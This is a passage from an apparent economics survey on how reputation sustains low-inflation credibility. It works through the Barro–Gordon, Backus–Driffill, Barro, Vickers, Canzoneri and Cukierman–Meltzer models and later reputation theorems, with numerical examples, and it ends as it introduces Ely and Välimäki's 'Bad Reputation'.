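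Alnowaihi and Levine (1994), in *Can Reputation Resolve the Monetary-Policy Credibility Problem*, treat these cases separately. They require equilibria to be chisel-proof, meaning that the private sector never gains by going along with a small breach. If the private sector can coordinate, they find that low but nonzero inflation survives as an equilibrium. If it consists of many small agents who can't coordinate, the result can still hold, but in a game between successive monetary administrations. They address the worry about small breaches better than Rogoff's objection, because in the first case they assume the coordination that Rogoff wanted explained.

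### How a known last year unravels trust

Enforcement comes only from losses in later years, so a governor who cares about nothing after her term faces no enforcement in her last year. If everyone knows when that year will come, backward induction removes enforcement from every earlier year too, whether her term lasts three years, as in the earlier example, or 60.

The argument is valid, but it depends on a unique equilibrium in the last period, a definite end and complete indifference to what comes afterwards. Relaxing any of these conditions can restore trust.

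In the running example, the policymaker prefers 2% whatever people expect, so the last year has only one equilibrium. Rogoff constructs a case with two. If the harm from extra inflation levels off over some range, a policymaker who faces high expectations may prefer meeting them to causing a deep recession. Suppose the last year then has a low-inflation equilibrium with a loss of 2 and a high-inflation equilibrium with a loss of 5. People expect the low one if the policymaker kept his promise the year before, and the high one if he didn't. If he cheats in the second-to-last year, he loses an extra 3 the year after, which counts as 2.7 at q = 0.9. That is enough to deter him if he would gain 2 by cheating.

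This may be a realistic possibility. Dennis and Kirsanova warn that policymakers with discretion can get caught in "expectations traps and coordination failures" when people look ahead. But reputation, the proposed remedy, works by adding equilibria, so it makes the coordination problem worse.

**An uncertain end.** Suppose that after every year there is an 80% chance that the game continues. A loss next year then counts only 0.8 times as much, because it may never happen. A q of 0.95 becomes 0.76, and π* is 0.27%. The game lasts five years on average, but if everyone knew it would last exactly five, inflation would be 2% throughout. An uncertain end can keep inflation below 2% only if there is no year by which the game must end. If people know it will be over by year 20, the unraveling starts from there, even if the game will probably end sooner.

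Rogoff also considers a policymaker who gives a very small weight to events after his term. This barely restrains him in his last year, but it does bring inflation slightly below 2%. People therefore have a little trust to withdraw in that year, which gives him a reason to behave somewhat better the year before. The effect grows quickly as one works back to the start of the term.

Suppose q is 0.9 until the last year of a governor's six-year term, and much lower from then on. For each year, the table gives the lowest inflation rate that one year of distrust can enforce.

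| Value of q from the last year onward | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.001 | 0.11% | 0.19% | 0.60% | 1.35% | 1.88% | 2.00% |
| 0.01 | 0.11% | 0.12% | 0.30% | 0.89% | 1.62% | 1.96% |

A governor can start her term with almost no inflation even if she gives the year after it only one thousandth of the weight she gives the current year. The prediction of complete unraveling is therefore very fragile. The milder prediction that reputation should weaken as the end approaches still holds.

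Rogoff doubts that policymakers often face a known end. If one chairman of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, turns out to be a cheat, people have reason to suspect the next one, because the same process selected both. A chairman who cares about the country would take that into account. A ruler who only wants revenue while he is in power might not, but such rulers seldom have fixed terms. Rogoff also cites evidence that governments distort policy most before elections in which the incumbent is running again, which is the opposite of what a theory based on final terms would predict.

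Institutions can lengthen the horizon too. The Reserve Bank of Australia's survey, *Time-Consistent Policy*, suggests an unelected monetary authority whose horizon is effectively infinite. Rogoff mentions long and overlapping terms of office, though he notes that decisions by a group may be harder to predict. These proposals rely on an institution to make reputation work, which brings them close to delegation. (Another remedy is to suppose that people are unsure what type of policymaker they face, which leads to a different theory of reputation.)

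### Whether the case for legal limits survives

Rogoff concluded in 1986 that it was "certainly too soon" to say that reputation had substantially weakened the case for legal constraints on monetary policy. He accepted that concern for reputation probably restrains governments, but he objected to considering only the best equilibrium and then recommending institutions as if people were sure to reach it. If nobody knows which equilibrium the others have in mind, that uncertainty is a drawback of leaving policymakers unconstrained.

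Later theory has answered part of this. The unraveling argument looks weak, and Chari and Kehoe showed that the punishment story makes sense when no private individual has any influence. But theory still does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach. Li and Pei find that the patient player's behaviour is not settled even when there is some chance that he is a committed type, who always keeps his promise. If he is in fact opportunistic and very patient, his average payoff must be close to what commitment would give him, or better, yet he takes the promised action almost all the time in some equilibria and much less often in others.

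Legal limits don't entirely avoid the coordination problem either. Rogoff finds it plausible that reputation ultimately sustains every rule, including a constitution, which survives because people believe that revoking it would have uncertain and probably bad consequences. A law does have a practical advantage over an announcement because repealing it takes time. If surprise inflation brings only short-term benefits, even a short delay can remove much of the temptation, because people can revise their wage agreements before the policy changes.

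## Reputation as belief about type: the Backus–Driffill and Barro models

In Barro and Gordon's model, people already know what the policymaker wants, so they can't learn anything about him from his conduct. They distrust him after a breach because each of them expects the others to. In a rival theory of reputation, people don't know what type of policymaker they have. He may be committed, and keep his promise whatever he could gain by breaking it, or opportunistic, and keep it only while doing so is in his interest. His reputation is the probability that people attach to his being committed. If he breaks the promise, this probability falls to zero, because a committed policymaker would never have done so. People then have a reason to distrust him that doesn't depend on a shared rule of punishment.

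### From rival firms to central banks

The theory came from the study of competition between firms. Kreps and Wilson, and separately Milgrom and Roberts, published versions of it in 1982. In these models, an established firm faces a series of possible rivals. Cutting prices to fight a rival costs the firm more than sharing the market, so it has no reason to fight the last one. By backward induction it has no reason to fight the earlier ones either, and the rivals know this. But if they see a small chance that the firm is a type that always fights, an ordinary firm may fight early on so that later rivals take it for a fighter and stay away.

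Kreps and Wilson's method starts with a player's possible types and the probability that others assign to each. The others revise these probabilities as they watch the player act, and the player takes their learning into account when choosing what to do. The outcome is a sequential equilibrium if everyone's plan is the best available to them at every point, given beliefs that follow from the evidence.

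Backus and Driffill (1985), in *Inflation and Reputation*, applied the method to inflation. In their model, the public faces either a "hard-nosed" government, which never inflates, or a "wet" one, which would like to inflate but may imitate the hard-nosed one for a time. Barro (1986), in *Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information*, built a similar model in which both types want what the typical citizen wants. The committed type can bind himself to zero inflation, while the opportunist cannot.

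The two models treat the public differently. In Backus and Driffill's model, people can expect only zero inflation or the full discretionary rate, and they sometimes choose between the two at random. Barro objects that such a choice isn't really a forecast. In his model, people expect the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes, and only the opportunist randomizes. He also objects to treating the public as a single strategic player, as Backus and Driffill did in another paper. That assumption might suit one trade union bargaining for the whole economy, but it would then be unclear why the economy had the distortions that make surprise inflation attractive.

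The difference matters less to the policymaker than to the public. His loss rises in proportion to the inflation rate people expect, so his average loss is the same whether the public always expects 0.9% or expects 2% with a probability of 45% and zero otherwise.

### How much a clean year proves

Let α be the probability that people attach to the policymaker being committed, and let p be the chance that an opportunist with a clean record delivers zero inflation this year. A committed policymaker always delivers zero. If people see zero inflation, Bayes' rule gives their new belief as

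new α = α / [α + (1 − α)p]

The denominator is the total probability of seeing zero inflation, and the numerator is the part that comes from committed policymakers. With α = 0.10 and p = 0.5, a year of zero inflation raises the belief that the policymaker is committed to 0.18. If p = 0, a year of zero inflation proves that the policymaker is committed, because an opportunist would have cheated. If p = 1, the belief does not change, because an opportunist would also have kept inflation at zero.

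In game theory, different types are pooling when they behave alike, so observers learn nothing about type from their conduct, and separating when they behave differently, so observers can tell them apart. When p is between 0 and 1, good conduct is some evidence of commitment but not proof.

Inflation occurs only if the policymaker is an opportunist and chooses to cheat, in which case he delivers b/a. People therefore expect

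πᵉ = (b/a)(1 − α)(1 − p)

### When an opportunist stops pretending

In Barro's model, the policymaker's term ends in a known period T. In that period an opportunist has no reason to protect his reputation, so he cheats with certainty (p = 0). If he cheats earlier, people learn his type, and by backward induction they expect and get the discretionary inflation rate in every remaining period.

Before the last year, an opportunist with a clean record has to decide whether to cheat now or keep up the pretence for another year. Take a = 1 and b = 2 again. Cheating now improves this year's result by 2 whatever people expect. If he waits, he can cheat next year against people who expect only πᵉ, for a loss of 2 − 2(2 − πᵉ). Had he cheated this year, he would face a loss of 2 next year. Waiting therefore saves him 2(2 − πᵉ) a year from now, and with a discount rate r he is indifferent when

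2 = 2(2 − πᵉ)/(1 + r)

This gives πᵉ = 1 − r, or (b/a)(1 − r)/2 in general. At r = 0.1, the policymaker is indifferent between cheating now and waiting if people will expect 0.9% inflation next year. He waits if they will expect less, because a surprise next year will be worth more, and cheats now if they will expect more.

Combining this with the formula for expected inflation gives Barro's central condition:

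(1 − α)(1 − p) = (1 − r)/2

The left side is the probability that people attach to seeing inflation this year. At r = 0.1, it has to be 45%.

Late in the term, an opportunist's behavior can't be predictable. Suppose it is the second-to-last year and people put the chance of commitment at 30%. If they were sure that an opportunist would cheat this year, they would take zero inflation as proof of commitment and expect zero again next year. An opportunist could then wait and cheat next year for a discounted gain of 3.6, well above the 2 he could gain by cheating now, so he wouldn't cheat now. If people were sure that an opportunist would behave this year, zero inflation wouldn't change their belief. They would expect 1.4% inflation in the final year, so waiting would be worth only 1.1 and he would cheat now. The only consistent outcome is that people are just unsure enough about what an opportunist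 will do to leave him indifferent between cheating now and waiting.

The condition also fixes how fast the belief rises. If people see a 45% chance of inflation, they see a 55% chance of zero inflation, and Bayes' rule divides α by this figure after a clean year. In general, each clean year in this phase multiplies α by 2/(1 + r). Since p = 0 in the last year, α must then equal (1 + r)/2, and working backwards gives

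α in period t = [(1 + r)/2]^(T + 1 − t)

### An eleven-year term

Suppose the term runs from year 0 to year 10, r is 0.1, and the public starts with a belief of 0.10 that the policymaker is committed. Calculated backward from the last year, the required belief is 0.55 in year 10, 0.30 in year 9, 0.17 in year 8 and 0.09 in year 7. The starting belief is already above the year 7 figure, so it does not need to rise before then.

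To follow the arithmetic, imagine 1,000 policymakers in this position, of whom 100 are committed and 900 are opportunists.

| Year | Belief that he is committed (start of year) | Chance that an opportunist behaves | Inflation people expect | Clean records at end of year, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 0.10 | 1 | 0% | 1,000 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.80% | 601 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.90% | 331 |
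| 9 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.90% | 182 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90% | 100 |

The term has three phases. In years 0 to 6, an opportunist delivers zero inflation for certain. In years 7 to 9 he may cheat in any year, and in year 10 he cheats if he hasn't already. About 44% of opportunists cheat in year 7, and only 9% keep a clean record until the last year. (Barro's table of phase lengths makes the random phase one period shorter than his equations imply, apparently because of rounding.)

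At the start of year 7, people have watched seven years of perfect conduct and still put the chance of commitment at 10%, because they know an opportunist would have behaved the same way. If the term ran to year 60, the random phase would begin only three years before the end, so people would still put the chance at 10% after 57 perfect years.

The clean record in those years is uninformative because concern for reputation leads even an opportunist to keep inflation at zero. Good conduct is evidence of commitment only in a year when an opportunist might have cheated. The public can therefore see several years of zero inflation without learning whether the policymaker would deliver it if he had less to lose. Someone who looked only at the record would probably become more confident each year, and would be most surprised if inflation rose in year 7.

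This model avoids two of the objections to Barro and Gordon's. A known end date no longer destroys trust from the start, because it has effects only in the last few years. The model also has a single equilibrium for a given starting belief. Barro rules out the alternatives by showing that people's expectations in them would be inconsistent with what an opportunist would want to do.

Impatience lengthens the random phase. At r = 0.5, it begins in year 2 of the eleven-year term. If r is 1 or more, so that a loss next year counts at most half as much as one today, an opportunist cheats immediately. In the punishment model, permanent distrust stops sustaining zero inflation at the same threshold. The thresholds match because an opportunist who is exposed here is also distrusted for the rest of the game. If the term has no end and r is below 1, any positive starting belief keeps inflation at zero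 throughout.

### Why expected inflation doesn't fall

In years 8 to 10, the probability people assign to the policymaker being committed rises from 0.17 to 0.55, but they keep expecting 0.9% inflation. Barro calls this finding puzzling and thinks it is discouraging for anyone who hopes to lower expectations by building a reputation.

Expected inflation stays at 0.9% because two changes cancel out. With each year of a clean record, a policymaker is more likely to be committed, but if he is an opportunist, he is also more likely to cheat because the end is closer. These changes must cancel exactly, because if expected inflation were about to fall below 0.9%, every opportunist would wait to cheat until the surprise was bigger, and people would have no reason to expect inflation this year.

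To check whether the result depended on his simple loss formula, Barro added a cost that grows with the square of the surprise. Expected inflation then oscillated around a constant rate but still showed no tendency to fall. He conjectured that more complicated formulas would give similar results.

Rogoff points out that expected inflation stays flat only for people who know that the policymaker hasn't cheated so far. A forecaster in year 0 has to allow for the possibility that he will cheat before the year she is forecasting. In the example, she would forecast inflation of 0.8% for year 7, 1.3% for year 8, 1.6% for year 9 and 1.8% for year 10. Backus and Driffill mention in passing that their model produces something like an electoral cycle, since average inflation rises towards the end of a term. But Rogoff notes that average output doesn't rise with it, because booms under opportunists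 offset recessions under committed policymakers.

In the model, rational forecasts can also look irrational when tested against data. A committed policymaker keeps inflation at zero in years 7 to 10, but people expect some inflation every year because they allow for a large surprise, so their errors all go in the same direction. Barro compares this to the "peso problem", where people keep expecting a country to devalue a fixed currency and are wrong every year until it does.

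He expects long runs of data to show many small negative surprises and a few large positive ones. How lopsided they are depends on the discount rate, r. At r = 0.1, in the later part of the random phase, a year without inflation has a 55% chance and is a surprise of −0.9 points, while cheating has a 45% chance and is a surprise of +1.1 points. This pattern would be hard to tell from ordinary bad forecasting. At r = 0.5, the surprises are −0.5 and +1.5 points, and inflation occurs only one time in four.

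### The cost of being doubted

A committed policymaker keeps his promise and still causes a recession in each of the last four years, because wages were set in expectation of inflation that doesn't come. The loss in each of years 8 to 10 is 1.8, only slightly better than the 2 under discretion. In the 1984 version of their paper, Backus and Driffill concluded that this is why attempts to reduce inflation may lead to recession even when prices are perfectly flexible.

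The table below shows the total loss over the eleven years, discounted to year 0 at r = 0.1. The loss would be 14.3 if people were certain that the policymaker was an opportunist.

| Chance of commitment at the start | Years in which an opportunist behaves for certain | Total loss if he is committed | Total loss if he is an opportunist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | none | 13.5 | 12.7 |
| 1% | 0 to 2 | 7.6 | 6.8 |
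| 10% | 0 to 6 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 0 to 8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

In every row, the country does better if its policymaker turns out to be an opportunist, because he gets the benefit of one surprise. An opportunist is indifferent about when in the random phase to cheat, so one can assume he waits until year 10. Until then the opportunist and the committed policymaker have identical results, and in year 10 only the opportunist gains from people's low expectations.

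The country nevertheless does better when more of the policymakers in the pool it draws from are committed. As Barro explains, their presence leads people to expect low inflation, which benefits whoever holds office. Much of the benefit of a committed policymaker therefore goes to others. If he could choose between commitment and opportunism after people had formed their belief about the pool, he would choose opportunism, so the original time inconsistency problem would recur in that choice.

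Barro recognized that a policymaker whom people doubt might do better to commit to an inflation rate other than zero, but he had made little progress in finding that rate.

### Where the starting belief comes from

The table's results depend heavily on the public's initial belief. Barro interprets this belief as the share of potential policymakers who can commit themselves. But people would have to know that share, and the model includes no way for them to learn it. Rogoff calls the initial belief a "free parameter" and says that a better theory would explain how it changes from one government to the next. Depending on the value an economist chooses, the same model can predict inflation next year or in seven years.

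The objection is weaker for long horizons. At r = 0.1, halving the starting belief makes the random phase start little more than a year earlier. Even if people think there is only a one in a thousand chance that the policymaker is committed, a term ending in year 60 begins with 49 years of zero inflation. For a three-year term, however, the outcome depends almost entirely on the starting belief.

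The length of the horizon, T, depends on what the model describes. Barro suggests that T need not be the end of a term of office and may instead reflect how long the types differ. Rogoff considers the predictions about the final periods perhaps the least robust part of the theory, because he doubts that the horizon has a known end. That doubt weakens the predictions about timing more than the finding that an opportunist will imitate a committed type while he has enough to lose.

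Barro would prefer a theory in which inflation depended less on policymakers' individual traits and more on institutions. But if all policymakers were alike, the public would have nothing to learn from their conduct, and the model would reduce to the earlier ones, which have multiple equilibria and require an infinite horizon.

### When toughness proves itself

It matters a good deal whether the types differ in their ability to commit or in how much they dislike inflation, though Barro thought it made little difference. A policymaker bound to zero inflation can't distinguish himself from an imitator, but one who merely dislikes inflation more than others chooses freely each year and can look for a policy that an imitator wouldn't be willing to copy.

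Vickers (1986) studied this case in *Signalling in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information*, calling policymakers "dry" if they care more about inflation than unemployment and "wet" if they care more about unemployment. In Rogoff's account of the result, a dry policymaker may prove his type by temporarily pushing prices down.

A two-year version of the running example shows how. Suppose b = 2 for both types, while a is 1 for the wet policymaker and 4 for the dry one, and q = 0.9. In the second year neither policymaker has a reputation to protect, so the wet one chooses 2% inflation and the dry one 0.5%. Both gain if people expect 0.5% that year instead of 2%, and the gain is worth 2.7 in the first year.

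Zero inflation in the first year wouldn't prove that the policymaker is dry, because a wet one would accept a loss of 2, compared with his preferred rate, for a benefit of 2.7. But if prices have to fall by a third of one per cent, the wet policymaker's loss rises to slightly more than 2.7, and he would rather reveal that he is wet. The dry policymaker loses only about 1.4 from the same policy, because he already wanted low inflation. So he lets prices fall, people recognize him as dry, and the next year he can return to 0.5% inflation.

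Under separation, people learn the policymaker's type, which they don't under pooling, but the dry policymaker causes a recession in the first year that he wouldn't need if they already knew it. The wet one can't pass for dry, so he delivers 2% from the start. Reputation then helps people tell the two types apart but doesn't restrain the wet one. Rogoff expects this outcome when few periods remain, since a wet policymaker then has less to gain from imitating a dry one. He adds that in a richer model tough policymakers might also signal their type in other ways, for example through the budget deficit or by appointing conservatives to run the central bank.

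Driffill, in *Macroeconomic Policy Games with Incomplete Information*, tried to reconcile the two results. He allowed for a somewhat broader range of uncertainty about the government's preferences and found that it still led to low or zero inflation, as in his paper with Backus and in Barro's. His more general model also accounts for Vickers's separating outcome, which came from a very similar structure. Pooling therefore doesn't require exactly two types, but uncertainty about the government isn't enough to produce it. It also depends on what the tough type is free to do and how much each type would give up to seem tough.

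### Commitment as a matter of degree

It's hard to believe that a central bank decides at random whether to inflate. Rogoff shows that the model doesn't need this assumption if policymakers differ by degree. He supposes that each of them has promised never to inflate and would suffer a one-off loss, between zero and some maximum, for breaking the promise. The policymaker knows his own loss, but the public knows only the range.

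This seems closer to how commitment works in practice. If a law fixes the growth of the money supply, a central bank might challenge it in court, pay the penalty, or change banking regulations so that the limit has little effect. The legislature might also repeal the law after the bank broke it. Outsiders can't easily tell how troublesome the bank would find all this.

In the equilibrium that Rogoff describes, no policymaker inflates early on if the term is long enough. Those with the lowest cost of breaking their promise inflate first, and those with higher costs follow in later years. Each policymaker knows exactly what he will do, but people can't predict it because they don't know his cost. Suppose q = 0.9 and one policymaker in ten has a cost high enough that he keeps his promise even in the last year. Rogoff's equations then give a 29% chance that a policymaker who has not yet inflated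 will do so in the fourth-to-last year. The chance rises to 46%, 48% and 49% in the three years after that.

The long honeymoon still occurs without coin tossing, but expected inflation now keeps rising instead of staying constant, so a clean record still doesn't lower expectations. A policymaker gives up less by breaking his promise now if people will expect more inflation next year even after a clean record. Expectations therefore have to keep rising to tempt policymakers with higher costs.

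The equilibrium isn't always unique either. Suppose people expect every policymaker to inflate in the first year and, if one doesn't, expect him to do it in the second. Keeping the promise then earns him no trust and brings a recession, so over a long enough term even policymakers with high costs may inflate at once. Rogoff can rule this out if some policymakers are "robots", who keep their promise whatever people believe. If all policymakers are free to choose, bizarre beliefs about what good conduct means can still be self-fulfilling. The coordination problem that made the punishment model so hard to use therefore remains in part, as a question of how people interpret conduct they didn't expect.

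### What a doubted government should announce

The early models take the promise of zero inflation as given. In *Reputation and the Credibility of Inflation Plans*, Kostadinov and Roldán (2024) let the government choose what to promise. The government announces a path of inflation targets, and people think there is some chance that it is a type that will follow that path exactly. Otherwise it is an opportunist that chose the announcement for its effects and can depart from it at any time.

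They also assume that inflation each quarter equals the rate the government aimed for plus a random error, so a rate above the target may be bad luck. The opportunist's reputation then tends to decline gradually instead of vanishing at the first breach, and he loses more of it on average after a larger overshoot. Driffill had earlier found, tentatively, that such shocks substantially weaken the discipline of reputation. Kostadinov and Roldán take the noise as given and ask which plans perform best under it.

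A government's reputation is the probability people assign to its being committed, while the credibility of its plan is how close they expect inflation to be to the plan's targets. A government with almost no reputation can still have a fairly credible plan if an opportunistic government would have good reason to keep inflation near those targets.

Kostadinov and Roldán compute their results numerically, using parameter values that fit the American economy and give a discretionary inflation rate of about 2% a year. They find that the government should usually announce a gradual disinflation, with inflation targets that start high and fall towards a rate above zero. In one version of the model, there is a fixed probability that the government becomes committed to whatever it has announced. When that probability is close to zero, the best plan starts at about 1.6% and approaches about 0.6%.

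A high inflation target today is easy to keep because it leaves little room for surprise inflation. Lower targets later make today's reputation more valuable, since people who trust the government will then expect lower inflation. If the government promised zero inflation immediately, it would be more tempted to overshoot and would lose its reputation faster. People would foresee this and expect higher inflation from the outset. Barro and Gordon's policymaker made his promise credible by allowing a little inflation every year, whereas this government allows more at first and less later.

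A government that could fully bind itself would also start with high inflation, but would cut it to practically zero within a year and a half. A doubted government shouldn't promise that, because it would be unlikely to keep the promise. In Kostadinov and Roldán's model, inflation has no momentum of its own, and the doubted government lowers it more slowly only because of its incentives. They note that an observer might mistakenly attribute the slower path to such momentum or to the government wanting to avoid a recession.

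An opportunist cannot expect to gain reputation after announcing a plan, whatever the plan is. If people think he will follow it exactly, they learn nothing when he does, as in the first seven years of Barro's example. If they think he will depart from it, his conduct will on average lower his reputation. He can only choose a plan that slows this decline.

It also helps if missed targets affect later ones. Under what Kostadinov and Roldán call a gradual feedback rule, the government adds part of any overshoot to its next target, so a bad quarter doesn't leave it with a target it has little reason to meet. This makes the plan more credible, even though the rule might seem to excuse failure.

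These results come from a restricted set of plans, each defined by a starting rate, a long-run rate and a speed of adjustment. The gains from choosing well among them look modest, since the losses Kostadinov and Roldán plot for different starting and long-run rates vary by only about 3%. The advice applies to a government that can't bind itself. Kostadinov and Roldán contrast their model with work by Lu, King and Pastén, in which the government that chooses the plan can bind itself and therefore announces one that helps people tell it apart from the alternative type.

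## What reputation guarantees when conduct is seen imperfectly

In Barro's model, an opportunist imitates a committed policymaker for most of his term, but the model has only two types and a known last year. Levine and Fudenberg (1989) proved a much more general result in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*. A long-lived player faces a series of opponents who each care only about the current round and who believe there is some chance, however small, that he always takes the action he would most like to commit to. If he is patient enough, he gets almost as much in every equilibrium as real commitment would give him, even if he is an opportunist.

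### At most six periods of doubt

Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, gives a short proof that limits how many times people can doubt a player who always keeps his promise. Suppose they start with a 1% belief that he is committed, and they trust him in a given period only if they think he is more likely than not to keep his promise. As in Barro's model, each kept promise divides their belief by the probability they had given to his keeping it. In a period when they doubted him, that probability was at most one half, so their belief at least doubles. Six doublings take it from 1% to 64%, and a seventh would take it past 100%, so they can doubt him in at most six periods, however long the game lasts.

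The six periods needn't come at the start or in a row. There can be up to three such periods if the starting belief is 10%, and up to 19 if it is one in a million.

Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, show what this is worth to a firm that chooses between high and low effort. Each customer chooses between a customized product and a standard one, and wants the customized one only if high effort is at least as likely as low. The firm's payoffs are:

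| | Customer buys customized | Customer buys standard |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2 | 0 |
| Low effort | 3 | 1 |

Low effort always earns the firm 1 more than high effort, so in a single round it shirks, the customer buys the standard product, and the firm earns 1. If it could bind itself to high effort, it would earn 2. An unbound firm that works hard in every period does worst if customers doubt it in the first six, so its discounted average payoff is at least 2q⁶, where q is the discount factor. This minimum is 1.88 at q = 0.99. At q = 0.9 it is 1.06, barely more than the 1 the firm could earn with no reputation, and at q = 0.8 it is below 1, so the guarantee is worthless.

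For a patient firm, this removes most of the equilibria that made the punishment theory hard to use. If customers are certain that the firm is an opportunist, any average from 1 to 2 is possible, but if they see a small chance that it is committed, only averages close to 2 are possible. Mailath and Samuelson stress that this guarantee holds even if customers also suspect the firm of being other, stranger types, because it depends only on the probability of the committed type.

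The guarantee covers the firm's payoff, but customers can infer very little from it. As in the early years of Barro's model, a clean record may leave their belief about the firm's type unchanged. They can't count on high effort either. With these payoffs, Li and Pei's formula allows equilibria in which a very patient opportunist works hard only a third of the time. In two thirds of periods it works hard with probability one half, just enough to sell the customized product, and in the rest it shirks openly. The firm still earns an average of 2, but customers average about 1.3, compared with 3 from a committed firm.

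The theorem also requires opponents who care only about the current round. Pei (2020), in *Reputation Building under Observational Learning*, cites work by Cripps and Thomas and by Chan in which reputation fails when both sides are equally patient. Wage-setters fit the theorem fairly well, but a single trade union bargaining for the whole economy would not.

People must also be able to see what the player does when they don't trust him. Levine and Fudenberg warn that their result needs changing when the players don't move simultaneously. In Mailath and Samuelson's example, the customer first decides whether to buy, and a firm without customers can't show that it would have worked hard. There is then an equilibrium in which nobody ever buys, even if customers think the firm may be committed to working hard. Central banks don't have this problem, because there is an inflation figure every year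 whether people trust them or not.

### Why honest central banks must sometimes suffer

The public can't tell from inflation alone what the central bank intended. Canzoneri (1984), in *Monetary Policy Games and the Role of Private Information*, modeled this problem. As Rogoff describes the model, the bank sets the money supply using a forecast of money demand that is imperfect and hidden from the public. If people could check the forecast, they would excuse every honest error and never need to punish the bank. Because they can't, the bank could blame any inflation on its forecast, so they stop trusting it for a period whenever inflation passes a cutoff, as Barro and Gordon had suggested.

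The running example, with a = 1 and b = 2, shows roughly how often this punishes an honest bank. Suppose actual inflation equals the bank's target plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points. Like Canzoneri's bank, it doesn't discount the future, and inflation above the cutoff brings two years of distrust. If the bank raises its target slightly above zero, it gains 0.02 for each hundredth of a point. Zero remains its best target only if each hundredth also adds 0.02 to the expected loss from distrust, which requires a cutoff of about 0.36%. An honest bank then crosses the cutoff by accident in about one trusted year out of 13. With a standard deviation of only 0.1 points and the cutoff recalculated to match, this would happen in about one trusted year out of 46.

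People in Canzoneri's model know the bank never cheats, but they punish it anyway. Rogoff doesn't find this especially plausible. He also notes that the best punishment rule is generally more complicated than a single cutoff, which makes it harder to believe that the public would settle on it.

The model explains why an economy can have bouts of high inflation even when people have coordinated on a good equilibrium. It also explains why unrelated forecasting errors can produce several years of high inflation in a row, since each spell of distrust follows a year in which prices rose too fast. Canzoneri suggests that the same problem would limit legislation, presumably because a court couldn't check the bank's forecast either.

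### A central bank that prefers to be hard to read

Canzoneri takes the bank's private information as given. Cukierman and Meltzer argued in 1986 that a central bank may create the obscurity itself. Rogoff illustrates their idea with a one-period example in which a = 1 and b is either 0 or 2 with equal probability. If people know b before they form their expectations, they predict inflation exactly. The bank's loss is then 0 when b is 0 and 2 when b is 2, for an average of 1.

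If people don't know b, they expect 1% inflation. When b is 2, the bank sets inflation at 2%, and the benefit of the one-point surprise exactly offsets the harm from inflation. When b is 0, the bank sets inflation at zero, and the negative surprise does it no harm. Its loss is 0 in both cases, so it would like to promise in advance to keep b secret. People's expectations are still right on average, but secrecy lets the bank create surprise inflation when it is most valuable.

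In Cukierman and Meltzer's full model, the bank's priorities shift over time and people try to infer them from the money supply. The bank can hide its priorities by deliberately using imprecise methods of control, but this makes inflation more variable. Cukierman and Meltzer don't claim that the bank's aims match society's. The Federal Reserve was an obvious place to apply the idea. *Strategic Considerations in Monetary Policy with Private Information* (Oh and Garfinkel, 1990) reports that the Fed was often criticized for not disclosing its policy committee's decisions immediately after meetings.

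Rogoff thinks secrecy might suit a central bank that is stuck with high discretionary inflation. A bank that people already trust has less to gain from secrecy, because it makes the bank's conduct harder to monitor and so brings more undeserved punishment. Secrecy and forecasting errors call for different reforms, since a disclosure law could reduce secrecy that a bank has chosen but wouldn't remove honest errors.

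### Why reputations wear out

In Canzoneri's model, people already know the bank's type. If they don't, noise slows their learning. Suppose the customers in Mailath and Samuelson's model see only a public review, which is good two times in three after high effort and one time in three after low effort. If customers initially see a 1% chance that the firm always exerts high effort, the model's bound allows at most about 81 periods of doubt on average, compared with six when they see effort directly.

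| Discount factor q | Guaranteed average if customers see effort | Guaranteed average if they see only reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.06 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.999 | 1.99 | 1.84 |
| 0.9999 | 2.00 | 1.98 |

Even so, when customers see only reviews and not effort, a very patient firm gains more from their belief that it might be committed to high effort. Mailath and Samuelson note that if reviews are this noisy and customers are certain the firm is an opportunist, the only equilibrium outcome is low effort in every period, because the threat of punishment has no effect. If customers are unsure of the firm's type, its payoff can still be close to 2.

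Mailath and Samuelson present a result they first proved with Cripps in 2004. If a player is an opportunist, and no single outcome can rule out commitment, people eventually become practically certain that he is an opportunist.

To see why, suppose they kept thinking he might be committed. They could do so only if they expected both types to behave alike from then on, since otherwise they would eventually learn his type from the record. They would then trust him whatever the latest review said. In time he would realise that bad reviews no longer mattered and would stop working hard. But then the two types would behave differently, which contradicts the assumption.

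Noise lets an opportunist use up his reputation a little at a time, as in Kostadinov and Roldán's model. With the reviews above, if a firm shirked in one period out of ten, customers' belief would typically take about 1,900 periods to fall from 50% to 1%. If the firm shirked half the time, the same fall would take about 78 periods.

This doesn't contradict the payoff guarantee, which concerns the firm's average payoff calculated from the start, when the distant future counts for little. Mailath and Samuelson describe equilibria in which a patient firm averages more than 1.75 and yet almost certainly ends up shirking forever, with customers buying the standard product. They think the late stage matters because an observer often doesn't know how old a relationship is. It also matters to anyone who cares about later customers.

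People may also learn about a player from sources other than his conduct. Suppose customers observe effort perfectly but also receive an independent clue each period about the firm's type. A very patient firm is still guaranteed a payoff of about 1.77 if the clue is right 60% of the time, but only about 1.02 if it is right 70% of the time, which is little more than it could get without a reputation.

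### When types change

Reputations can last if a player's type can change over time. In *Public Trust and Government Betrayal* (2006), Phelan studied a government that wants people to invest and is then tempted to seize what they have built. The government occasionally switches between being committed and being opportunistic, and the public can't see when this happens. After a betrayal, people know that the government was opportunistic, but also that it may have changed since. Trust therefore collapses after a betrayal and returns slowly.

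Suppose that each year a government of either type has a 5% chance of being replaced by the other type, and that an opportunist keeps its promise half the time. (In Phelan's model the opportunist's behaviour depends on how much people trust it.) The year after a betrayal, people think there is a 5% chance that the government is committed. Over four years of kept promises, that chance rises to 14%, 27%, 43% and then 59%. It never exceeds 95%, however long the government's record of keeping promises. In Barro and Gordon's model trust returns all at once when the punishment ends, and in Barro's it never returns.

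### The mechanic who was afraid to replace an engine

In the cases discussed so far, the wish for a good reputation makes opportunists behave better, at least for a while. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) showed that it can also make an honest expert useless.

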